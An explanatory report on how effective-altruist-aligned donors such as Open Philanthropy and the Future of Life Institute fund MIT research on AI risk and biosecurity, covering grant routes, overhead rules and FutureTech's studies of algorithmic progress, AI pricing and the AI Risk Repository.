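# Effective-altruist-aligned philanthropy and MIT's research on AI risk and biosecurity

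## The funders and how their money reaches MIT

Since 2019 a few donors have funded much of the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pandemics. Most of these donors are aligned with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. They have funded a group that measures trends in computing and AI, computer scientists who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend), a biologist's work on defences against engineered pathogens, doctoral students and a student club. The main funders are Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies and funds research.

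Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and people in the United States who had begun to rate charities by their results. Its adherents compare causes before they compare charities. Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes by three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional money could achieve. Many in the movement chose malaria or factory farming. Others gave priority to global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. They argue that a disaster of that size matters enormously even if it is unlikely, and that few donors work on it. Coefficient Giving also argues that a company at the frontier of AI or biotechnology gets the rewards of a new capability at once, while the risks are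 uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people.

The weak point of this grantmaking is measurement, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. Coefficient Giving concedes that for such a goal, a formal cost-effectiveness estimate of a single grant is not very illuminating. Its staff rely instead on intermediate goals and on ranking the candidates against each other. A grant to an MIT group working on AI or biosecurity therefore rests mostly on a programme officer's judgement of the people and the plan.

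### Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, fund most of these grants through a foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

Staff at Open Philanthropy normally choose a field, look for people to support in it, investigate a proposal and write a recommendation. Good Ventures usually pays, so Open Philanthropy's announcements tend to refer to it "recommending" a grant rather than "making" one. The grantee deals with the staff and may never meet the donors. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organisation as having worked, for most of its history, "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures".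 By November 2025 it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes.

Open Philanthropy took its new name on November 18, 2025, partly because outsiders treated it and Good Ventures as one organisation, which put off other donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" no longer fit well either. In 2014 it referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency, which included publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but staff stopped doing this as the organisation grew.

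Along with its name, the organisation changed how it raises money. Its former programmes are now funds that several donors can pay into, and it invites anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. In 2024 it directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures, and by November 2025 it had directed more than twice that amount for the year. This seems to have done little so far to widen the donor base for AI and biosecurity research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the outside money at more than $300 million over two years and reported that most of it went to global health. Of the two big pooled funds that Coefficient Giving describes, one has over $125 million for reducing lead poisoning and the other has over $120 million for economic growth and scientific progress. If an MIT group has a grant for AI research, the money probably still comes from one couple.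 Each fund's page is now meant to list the donors who agree to be named, which gives outsiders some way to check.

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving have supported GiveWell's operations, up to a limit of 20 percent of its operating expenses. MIT's *General Gift Acceptance Principles* contain no comparable limit on the share of a research group's budget that one donor may supply.

### The Future of Life Institute

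FLI has its own money and makes its own decisions. Most of that money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who gave the institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. The exact value depends on the valuation date. FLI opened its doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships the same year and named them after Buterin. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, is a physics professor at MIT.

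FLI can fairly be called "EA-aligned" if the term means overlapping priorities rather than membership. Both FLI and effective altruists prioritize preventing global catastrophes, and researchers move easily between the two circles. But FLI has focused on dangerous technologies from the start, rather than choosing them by comparison with causes such as malaria or animal welfare. It is also much more of a public campaigner, best known for a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

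FLI gives MIT researchers a source of funding separate from Tuna and Moskovitz. If Tuna and Moskovitz changed their minds about AI, FLI's fellowships could continue, and their funding could continue if FLI changed its mind. However, Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* announces that FLI will take no fellowship applications in the fall of 2026 while it reassesses the programme.

### Indirect costs

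Ways of funding MIT differ mainly in control and in overhead, the university's charge for indirect costs. Direct costs belong to one project, such as a graduate student's stipend, a postdoc's salary or laboratory supplies. Indirect costs are shared across the university and include building upkeep, data storage, radiation safety and compliance with federal regulations (MIT, 2026). They accounted for 29 cents of each federal research dollar spent on campus in the 2025 fiscal year.

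MIT recovers overhead costs through a rate that it negotiates with the federal government. MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* sets the on-campus rate at 62 percent for fiscal year 2026 and, provisionally, for 2027. The rate applies to only some direct costs, excluding tuition and equipment, for example, so a rate near 60 percent produces an overhead share of only 29 percent.

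Under Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, a university may charge at most 10 percent of a project's direct costs for overhead, and nothing on money that it passes to a partner institution. For a project with $100,000 of direct costs, all of them in MIT's base, MIT's full charge would be $62,000, but the funder would pay only $10,000. MIT would still incur the remaining $52,000 in overhead, which includes costs such as electricity.

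MIT in effect pays the facilities and administrative (F&A) costs that a funder does not cover. MIT's *Under-recovery of F&A Costs* states that the institute never waives or reduces the F&A charge on a sponsored research project, so other money has to fill the gap. Departments and laboratories draw on a central allocation and on their own resources, and researchers are supposed to request this help before submitting a proposal. The central allocation is for faculty, but deans may make exceptions for others, such as a research scientist who leads a group.

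A grant from this funder costs MIT money, so a department head has to want the project enough to approve a contribution. The published amount of the grant therefore understates the resources behind the work. The shortfall on a real project will usually be smaller than $52,000 per $100,000, because MIT charges no overhead on tuition and equipment, while the funder's 10 percent is calculated on them too. MIT's *Sponsor-Specific Under-recovery Guidance* does not let companies underpay overhead on their awards.

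### A sponsored award to MIT

In a sponsored award, MIT undertakes a described piece of work, and the sponsor pays for it and gets something in return, even if only results and reports. A payment that a press release calls a "grant" may be either a sponsored award or a gift. *Gifts vs. Grants* (Canizares, Nessralla and colleagues, 2017), a training presentation for MIT staff, lists the questions that the Office of Sponsored Programs asks about a draft agreement. The office checks whether the agreement includes a specific statement of work or a detailed budget, whether the sponsor gains rights in inventions or a right to audit, whether MIT owes reports beyond those sent as a courtesy to a donor, and whether MIT must return money it has not spent by a certain date. The more of these terms an agreement contains, the less it looks like a gift.

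The funder and the principal investigator, the researcher responsible for the project, share control of a grant. The investigator runs the work and spends the money within the agreed budget and scope. Under MIT's standard terms, a change of scope needs the sponsor's prior approval. Where a foundation's agreement does not cover some other change, MIT's *Foundation and Non Profit Sponsors* (2021) advises staff to assume that they need written permission for that as well. This could cause problems in AI research, because a work plan written two years ago may concern models that nobody uses any more. The researcher has to ask before changing the plan, though a friendly programme officer can approve the change by email.

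This route requires the most reporting. The sponsor typically receives a detailed account of spending, and MIT tracks the money separately. MIT applies its full negotiated overhead rate and covers whatever the funder refuses to pay.

A funder would choose this form when it wants a particular study done and wants to see it. The end date also helps the funder, because it forces a decision about renewal and the funder normally gets leftover money back. The end date is the main drawback for people whose salaries depend on the award, which university staff call soft money.

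### A gift to MIT

MIT's principles define a gift as a transfer for which the donor receives nothing of material value in exchange. Gifts are irrevocable, but the donor may name a department or activity for the money to support. MIT keeps sole authority over management, hiring and academic direction, and may redirect the money if the original purpose becomes impossible or impractical.

American law has no precise test for what counts as a gift. In the *Duberstein* case of 1960, the Supreme Court said that a gift comes from "detached and disinterested generosity", but left courts to decide each case on its facts. The MIT presenters also described an intermediate category. If a donor gets regular meetings with the researchers and a detailed account of expenditure, but no economic benefit, MIT does not class the payment as a gift but charges the fees that apply to gifts. Payments from an engaged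 philanthropic funder might well fall into this category.

A gift gives a researcher more freedom than a sponsored award. The donor sees only a high-level budget, and the researcher has no deadline for spending the money and doesn't have to return what is left. According to MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions* on gifts, donors of expendable funds "may" receive a report from the department that holds the money, which is much less reporting than a sponsor gets. A group can therefore save part of a gift to pay a postdoc between awards, which a sponsored award with a fixed period rarely allows.

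Gifts also have a reputation for low overhead, but the rate in MIT's 2017 fee schedule depended on how the money was spent. MIT charged nothing on faculty salaries or on stipends for postdoctoral fellows, 10 percent on graduate research assistants, materials and travel, and 59 percent, the full research rate at the time, on the salaries of research and administrative staff. The fees may have changed since. Under that schedule, a gift carried little overhead for a professor with many doctoral students but saved very little for a group made up mainly of staff scientists. The 10 percent charged on research assistants equals the maximum overhead rate that Coefficient Giving will pay a university.

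A prospective gift to MIT now has to pass a review that did not exist before 2019, when the extent of the institute's dealings with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, became public. According to an article in The Harvard Crimson, MIT had a one-page gift acceptance policy that did not cover controversial donors, and its gift policy committee no longer functioned. MIT set up an interim committee of three senior officers to vet gifts. In October 2019, MIT News announced two more committees. Tavneet Suri, an economist, led the one on principles for outside engagements. Peter Fisher led the one on process, which MIT told to use Epstein's gifts as case studies.

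Both committees had submitted their final reports by January 2021, according to The Tech's *Ad hoc faculty committees formed in response to MIT's Epstein ties* (2021). For a six-month trial that followed, L. Rafael Reif, then MIT's president, added two professors to the interim committee and lowered the thresholds for its automatic review of gifts. Senior staff screened smaller gifts. The committee examined about 150 gifts and the staff group nearly 600. In *Future of gift acceptance*, Reif then made the committee permanent, kept the two professors and the staff screening, and restored the original thresholds.

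The provost chairs the Gift Acceptance Committee, which typically meets monthly and records each decision and its basis. It also uses the screening questions that Suri's committee wrote. One set, in MIT's *Guidelines for Outside Engagements* (2021), covers individuals and any foundation whose funds come from "a single person, couple, or nuclear family". Good Ventures fits that description exactly, but a Coefficient Giving fund with a dozen contributors does not clearly fit it. FLI is hard to place because it is a non-profit that got most of its wealth from one man.

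None of these procedures addresses a laboratory's dependence on a single donor. The committee's published charge is to protect MIT's reputation by judging whether gifts are consistent with the institute's mission and values. That is a sensible response to Epstein's donations, but no item in the charge covers a reputable donor who pays for nearly all of a laboratory. The committee also reviews only gifts. Sponsored awards go through MIT's research administration, where staff review the terms of the agreement, although Suri's questions were written for other kinds of engagements too.

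### A fellowship attached to a student

A fellowship pays for a person's training. The funder generally awards it to an individual, and MIT administers the money on that person's behalf. According to the 2017 presentation, fellowships carried no overhead, whoever the sponsor was.

That is one attraction for a funder. The other is that it can pick promising people one at a time, in any laboratory, without first persuading a professor to build a programme. Spending depends on the fellow, within the fellowship's rules, but the stipend and tuition are largely fixed, so the remaining decisions are mostly about research expenses. Reporting requirements vary by fellowship, but the reports cover a person's progress, whereas a sponsored award would require deliverables.

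A fellowship gives the professor a student who costs the laboratory little, and it gives the student some independence from the professor's other grants. It doesn't pay for a laboratory manager or staff scientist, and the money ends when the student graduates, so it does not keep a research group going.

### A grant to an intermediary

The remaining route bypasses MIT's accounts. The funder gives to an outside non-profit, the intermediary, which spends the money for the benefit of people at the university. One intermediary, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, provides university researchers with services such as hiring staff and buying equipment. Another, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supports AI safety work around Harvard and MIT, and a third, the Centre for Effective Altruism, supports the movement's local and student groups. In December 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy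 recommended a grant of $612,470 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative for the running costs and office space of a student group, MIT AI Alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* reproduces the funder's description of the grant.

Here the non-profit intermediary controls the spending, subject to any terms agreed with the funder, and reports back to the funder. MIT's negotiated overhead rate does not apply because MIT never holds the money, but the grant may have to cover the intermediary's own running costs.

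An outside organisation can rent an office or hire a part-time employee without going through university procedures. A sponsored award would suit a student club badly in any case, because a club has no principal investigator or statement of work. But the intermediary holds the lease and the employment contracts, and it gains most of the administrative experience. MIT has no formal commitment to continue anything if the funding ends. The money also bypasses the gift review just described, though this is probably a side effect of the arrangement's convenience and not its purpose.

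### Limits of the public grant list

A search for MIT in Open Philanthropy's public grants database in November 2025 returned seven entries. Four are for research on AI trends, one is for adversarial robustness (whether AI systems hold up against inputs designed to fool them), and one is an $85,000 grant for a course. The seventh, $3.1 million to MIT's Koch Institute for pneumonia diagnostics, is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and Open Philanthropy files it under human health and wellbeing. It accounts for about an eighth of the money on the list, so counting the whole sum as AI and biosecurity funding would be a sizeable error.

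The omissions are harder to correct. The grant for MIT AI Alignment is missing, though it benefited MIT students, probably because each entry lists one recipient organisation and the recipient was the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. A pooled grant, which supports people at several universities through a single award, would likely be missing for the same reason. No grant to the MIT Media Lab appears either. The reason for that is less clear, because the Koch Institute is also a unit of MIT with its own name and does appear.

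The list also does not show which route a payment took. It gives a title, an organisation, a focus area, an amount and a date, but not whether MIT booked the money as a gift or as a sponsored award, so a reader cannot tell how far the funder could direct the work. MIT's audited accounts show gift revenue only in aggregate, and MIT generally honours a donor's request for anonymity. Searching for grants has become harder since the funder changed its name to Coefficient Giving, because each of its funds now presents its own selection of featured grants in place of the single database.

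## FutureTech: research on trends in computing and AI

FutureTech received about four-fifths of the money in Open Philanthropy's list of MIT grants. The group mostly measures AI rather than building it or making it safer. Its researchers track how fast computing and AI are improving and study how that improvement affects the economy. Its director, Neil Thompson, used to be an assistant professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management. He now works in both of the MIT units that run FutureTech, the computer science laboratory CSAIL and the Initiative on the Digital Economy.

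### The four awards

Thompson's support from this funder began with a grant of $275,344 in November 2020, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research*. Open Philanthropy exactly doubled the amount to $550,688 in October 2021, possibly to pay for a second period on the same budget, though neither organisation explains the change. The money was for three projects: studying how algorithmic improvement affects economic growth, gathering data on the performance and computing use of machine-learning methods, and estimating the cost of deep-learning projects.

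In March 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $13,277,348 over four years, 24 times the earlier sum, for Thompson to hire staff and expand his lab. MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project* presents this award as the group's founding money, so FutureTech owes its present form to Good Ventures.

In July 2023, Open Philanthropy added $2,911,324 over four years. This came 16 months into the largest award, so it looks like an expansion rather than a renewal. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3,600,000, this time calling it a gift. The four awards total about $20.3 million.

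If MIT also treats the 2025 payment as a gift, Thompson can keep part of it to pay salaries after the four-year awards end, but a group of mostly research staff would probably save little on overhead.

The group is now large enough to carry out big projects alone. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which analysed how well AI does thousands of work tasks, had nine authors, all of whom listed FutureTech as their affiliation. A separate team of eight leads the group's work on AI risks, some of them jointly with the University of Queensland. FutureTech also runs an annual conference and has held workshops on AI scaling, automation and the use of AI in science.

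### Why a funder worried about AI would pay for measurement

Open Philanthropy gives no reason for the awards beyond placing them in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. The research literature suggests why such a funder might want to support this work. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), pointed out that gains from better hardware and better algorithms multiply. Tracking only chips and spending will therefore underestimate how fast AI is advancing.

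According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers of the most compute-intensive models have increased their training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) about fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has improved twofold to sixfold a year. Together, these rates imply growth of 10 to 30 times a year, or 1,000 to 27,000 times over three years. The range comes from the uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency, and forecasters who cannot narrow it can say little about when a given capability will arrive.

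Algorithmic efficiency also affects who can build a dangerous system. If a training run costs $100 million today and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, the same result will cost about $1.2 million in four years, which many more organisations can afford. Rules that bind only the largest developers would then do little more than delay the spread of dangerous systems. The 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* examines this problem.

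Measurement reduces risk only if it helps governments or developers make better decisions, and an AI company can use the same numbers to plan its next model.

### What algorithmic progress means

Thompson studied ordinary algorithms, such as those for sorting or finding the shortest route, before his group turned to AI in earnest. In 2021 he and Sherry traced improvements across 113 algorithm problems. They found dramatic gains in 14 percent and gains at least as fast as Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, in 30 to 43 percent. About half had barely improved, according to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026). Later work on the same kind of data offered an explanation. For around half the problems, computer scientists already have an algorithm that no other can beat by more than a constant factor as the problem grows.

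Nobody has a comparable proof for machine learning, so researchers measure algorithmic progress empirically, as the fall in the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance.

The standard example is AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) repeats Hernandez and Brown's finding that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet's performance with 97.7 percent less compute, or about one forty-fourth as much. At a constant rate of improvement, the compute required would have halved every 15 to 16 months. A developer who used the same amount of compute in 2019 as in 2012 therefore had the equivalent of about 44 times as much at 2012 efficiency. Researchers call this adjusted quantity effective compute.

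Even here the rate is uncertain. Using a statistical model instead of retraining old systems, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute required for image classification halved every nine months. The definition also works only for levels of performance that the old systems reached. Most of the interest lies in levels they never reached at any budget, so researchers have to extrapolate to them.

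### Ho and colleagues on language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made that extrapolation for systems that predict text. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and that Open Philanthropy also funds. Thompson and two others listed FutureTech as an affiliation.

They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's error to its size and its training data:

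$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from data.

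Ho and colleagues then let better algorithms act as if they enlarged the model and the dataset. A model with N parameters in year Y counts as one with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}$$

parameters in a reference year Y₀, and data gets the same treatment. The constant α′ is the rate of progress that they want to know. Training compute is roughly six times N times D, so the two kinds of progress combine into one doubling time for effective compute:

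$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

If effective parameters doubled every 20 months and effective data every 15, for instance, effective compute would double about every 8.6 months.

The team collected results for more than 400 language models on three old collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Most of the results came from around 200 papers, and the team tested 25 models itself. Only about 231 models had the date, size and dataset that the equation requires, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper. The team compared about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

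In the preferred version, the compute required to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, or from a factor of roughly 5.3 down to 1.8 a year. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more to better performance over the period than these efficiency gains did.

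The estimate covers only the main training run, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It is best read as a record of past progress, because it leaves out fine-tuning, step-by-step prompting and other techniques that developers apply after training, which have become much more important since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes its own range of two to six times a year to a 2024 study, which is probably this one because the ranges match closely. If so, the report's range is not independent evidence for the estimate.

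A larger worry is the assumption that an algorithmic improvement helps small and large models equally. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, which would let progress depend on scale. Those versions predicted the held-out models almost as well as the preferred one, so the researchers could not tell from the data whether progress depends on scale.

### Does progress depend on scale?

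FutureTech revisited that assumption with its own experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced after 2017. For models matching the performance of a transformer trained with $10^{15}$ calculations, a tiny number by current standards, all the innovations tested together reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. At $10^{16}$ calculations, the reduction might be 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over the same years.

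The efficiency gains are far greater at large scale, and most of them come from two changes. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured in logarithms. If the total gain were 1,000-fold, transformers would contribute a factor of about 145 and everything else a factor of about 7. Most of the remaining gain comes from a better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022.

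This makes "2.7 times a year" a misleading summary. Progress seems to have come in a couple of jumps with slow refinement in between, and university labs and start-ups with small budgets benefited much less than big companies. There is also somewhat less reason to fear that dangerous capabilities will soon be cheap for everyone, at least when it comes to training.

The finding has also entered the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could cause explosive acceleration. Economists who model this usually multiply algorithm quality by the amount of compute, so better algorithms raise capability without limit even if the supply of chips stays the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the evidence on scale rules out this formula. It considers an extreme alternative in which a better algorithm helps only as long as there is enough compute to exploit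 it. In that case, automated researchers could invent much better methods but would have to wait for more data centres to benefit from them. The alternative is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how accurate it is, but it shows that a technical result about old neural networks can change a forecast that matters a great deal to this funder.

### The price of AI performance

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), FutureTech researchers Gundlach, Lynch and two colleagues measured how fast the cost of running an AI model, called inference cost, is falling. This cost determines who can use a model, while training cost determines who can build one.

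Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Gundlach and colleagues used the Internet Archive to recover the prices that Artificial Analysis listed from April 2024 to November 2025, and took the cheapest provider for each model. To get the price of running a whole benchmark, a standard set of test questions, they multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded each model using. The largest set has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. They also used SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs, and problems modelled on AIME, a mathematics competition.

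They then regressed the logarithm of price on the model's score and the date. The coefficient on the date gives the yearly fall in price at a given score. Their main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score.

Prices also fall because chips improve and companies cut their profit margins. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The table gives the resulting factors by which prices fall each year, with 90 percent confidence intervals.

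| Benchmark | All frontier models | Open frontier models, hardware removed | All open models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 0.85 (0.4–1.7) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) | 1.9 (1.0–3.6) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | no data | no data |

The first two columns of figures give the headline claims that prices fall five- to tenfold a year and that algorithms account for about threefold. In the last column, which covers all open models, the estimate for GPQA-Diamond is below 1, which would mean that performance became slightly more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers optimize for many things other than price on one test, such as speed, so the frontier better shows what is technically possible. That seems reasonable, since a buyer would choose from the frontier anyway. Still, the threefold figure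 depends on the choice of sample, and the interval for software repair is wide enough to include no progress.

The hardware correction may also be slightly off. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43 because they treat hardware costs as falling by 30 percent a year. But according to their source's title, performance per dollar improves by 30 percent, which would mean dividing by 1.3. The GPQA-Diamond figure would then be 3.5 instead of 3.2, a difference that hardly matters given the size of the intervals.

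The rate of decline also varied widely around the average. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance fell, but the cost of running the top-scoring model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends are possible because newer models use far more computation on each question. If the price of a token falls tenfold but one more point of accuracy takes a hundred times as many tokens, the record score costs ten times as much. Higher spending accompanied about half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond. Holding the price constant cuts the yearly improvement among frontier models from 1.30 to 0.68 on the paper's logarithmic scale. The effect on the other two tests is much smaller.

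This result is mixed for a funder concerned about misuse, because last year's capabilities spread quickly to people with little money, while the newest ones may stay with rich organisations for a while. Rising costs also make independent testing harder. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models now costs thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a small academic group.

### Other estimates

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated much faster declines in 2025, with the price of a fixed capability falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to three differences. Epoch AI priced individual tokens, which misses the growing number of tokens that recent models use. Its data began earlier, when the market was new and prices may have dropped unusually fast, and included about a tenth as many models for each benchmark.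 Erol and colleagues, who also counted the cost of whole answers, found that prices fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 on another, which is much closer to FutureTech's range.

Gundlach and colleagues also support their threefold figure with an experimental study of energy efficiency, in which Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a gain of 3.1 times between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware. But if that is the total over two years, the gain is less than 1.8 times a year, a much lower rate than the one it is cited to support.

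On the training side, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a rate of about six times a year, more than double the central estimate of 2024. The rate comes from a 2025 paper led by Ho, who this time combined many benchmarks into a single scale. The paper covers modern models and more varied tests, so some of the difference may be real acceleration and some a change in what is being measured.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a forecasting paper, combines four estimates of efficiency and gives FutureTech's inference figure half the total weight. It also notes that a fall in inference prices can hide extra spending on training. A developer can spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheap to run, for example through distillation, in which the smaller model learns from a larger model's answers. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as algorithmic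 progress, so part of their threefold gain may reflect costs that developers have moved from use to training.

A factor of about three per year is a reasonable working estimate for both training and use, though the evidence does not rule out two or six.

### Companies, chips and jobs

FutureTech's 2026 paper *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, goes beyond field-wide averages to examine whether some companies get more out of the same compute than others. The researchers compared models from the same period, adjusted for training compute, and estimated how much of the remaining difference depended on the developer. By this measure, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient as them.

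Microsoft's figure is so high that it raises doubts about what the method measures. A company that trains small models on text written by larger ones would look extraordinarily efficient, because the method does not count the compute used for the larger models. The researchers found some sign that developers of smaller models score better, but the result was not statistically significant. If the differences between companies are real, the field's average rate is of little use in predicting what an outsider could achieve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied hardware progress in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

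FutureTech's research on jobs also considers cost, as the 2020 project on deep learning did. The group's *Beyond AI Exposure* examines which tasks are cost-effective to automate with computer vision. Economists call a job "exposed" if AI could do its tasks, but an employer also has to consider whether the system would cost less than the wages it saves.

Mertens and colleagues studied whether AI capabilities advance in "crashing waves", with models going abruptly from useless to competent at a narrow set of tasks, or as a "rising tide", with performance improving gradually on most tasks at once. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI models' output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. The study found little sign of crashing waves. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from around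 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most such tasks between 88 and 97 percent of the time by 2030.

Success here means work of minimally sufficient quality, which is a low standard for many jobs, and the sample contains only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt. Within those limits, the gradual rise is reassuring in that it gives workers and governments time to notice. The result is weaker evidence about the dangers that worry this funder most, because a skill such as breaking into a secure network could appear suddenly without affecting an average over thousands of office tasks.

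### The AI Risk Repository

The group's most widely used product is a public database of AI risks, which contains no measurements of computing. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built it by combining published lists of these risks, because few of the lists covered the whole field and different lists used the same word for different dangers or different words for the same one.

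In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers, and found more than 17,000 documents. Two people screened them using software that learned from each decision and ranked the most likely candidates first. At the usual stopping point, the software had not surfaced one of four papers the team already knew to be relevant, so the screeners switched to another model, which found it almost at once. They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts for suggestions. They kept documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks and excluded those that were not in English or covered only one industry, country or type of risk.

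A team member copied the risks from each document, keeping as close as possible to the original wording. The team sorted them using best-fit framework synthesis, which starts from an existing classification, applies it to a sample of risks, revises it where risks do not fit, and repeats until the categories stop changing.

The process produced two classifications. The causal taxonomy records how a risk comes about, under three headings: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The team developed it from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the type of harm and grew out of a 2022 classification by Weidinger and colleagues. It has seven domains:

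- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

When someone uses AI to write fake news for political gain, for example, a human causes the risk intentionally, after the AI has been deployed. The domain taxonomy lists this risk under malicious actors and misuse.

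When it launched in August 2024, the database held 777 risks from 43 documents. It now holds 1,725 from 74. The team has also added a subdomain for risks from interactions between AI systems, bringing the total to 24 subdomains across seven domains. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covers 20.

The number of entries depends heavily on how finely each source divides its subject, so it does not measure how dangerous AI is, or even how many dangers people have thought of. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the April 2025 version added about 600 risks from only nine documents. That is 67 per document, compared with 18 at launch.

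The same caution applies to the percentages. In the first version, 51 percent of the risks were caused by an AI system and 34 percent by a human, which Slattery and colleagues listed as a key insight. In the March 2026 version, the shares are 42 and 38 percent. Adding documents was enough to shift the shares, so the shift need not reflect a change in AI.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. A single person extracted each risk and a single person coded it, so errors and personal judgement could enter at both steps. The domains overlap, but coders had to put each risk into the one that fitted best. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way. Keeping the original wording also means that a sentence like "the model generates biased text" counts as a risk that AI causes, even if its writer blamed the developers.

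For decision-makers, the database's most serious limitation is that it does not record how likely or severe each risk is. It lists both engineered pandemics and unfair hiring software, for example, but does not rank them. Slattery and colleagues reply that they meant it as a common starting point, not as an argument for any particular priority. The team, now called the MIT AI Risk Initiative, has since tried to fill the gap by surveying experts on which risks will cause the most severe harm. It also maintains a tracker of real incidents and maps of safeguards and regulations.

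Other organisations use the work. Credo AI, a company that sells tools for AI governance, built its set of controls partly on the Repository, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has praised it as a way to map incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counts more than 370,000 website users and 360 citations, including in the last two International AI Safety Reports. The figures are the Initiative's own, and it chose the testimonials. They are evidence that people consult the database, but not that any company or government acted more safely as a result.

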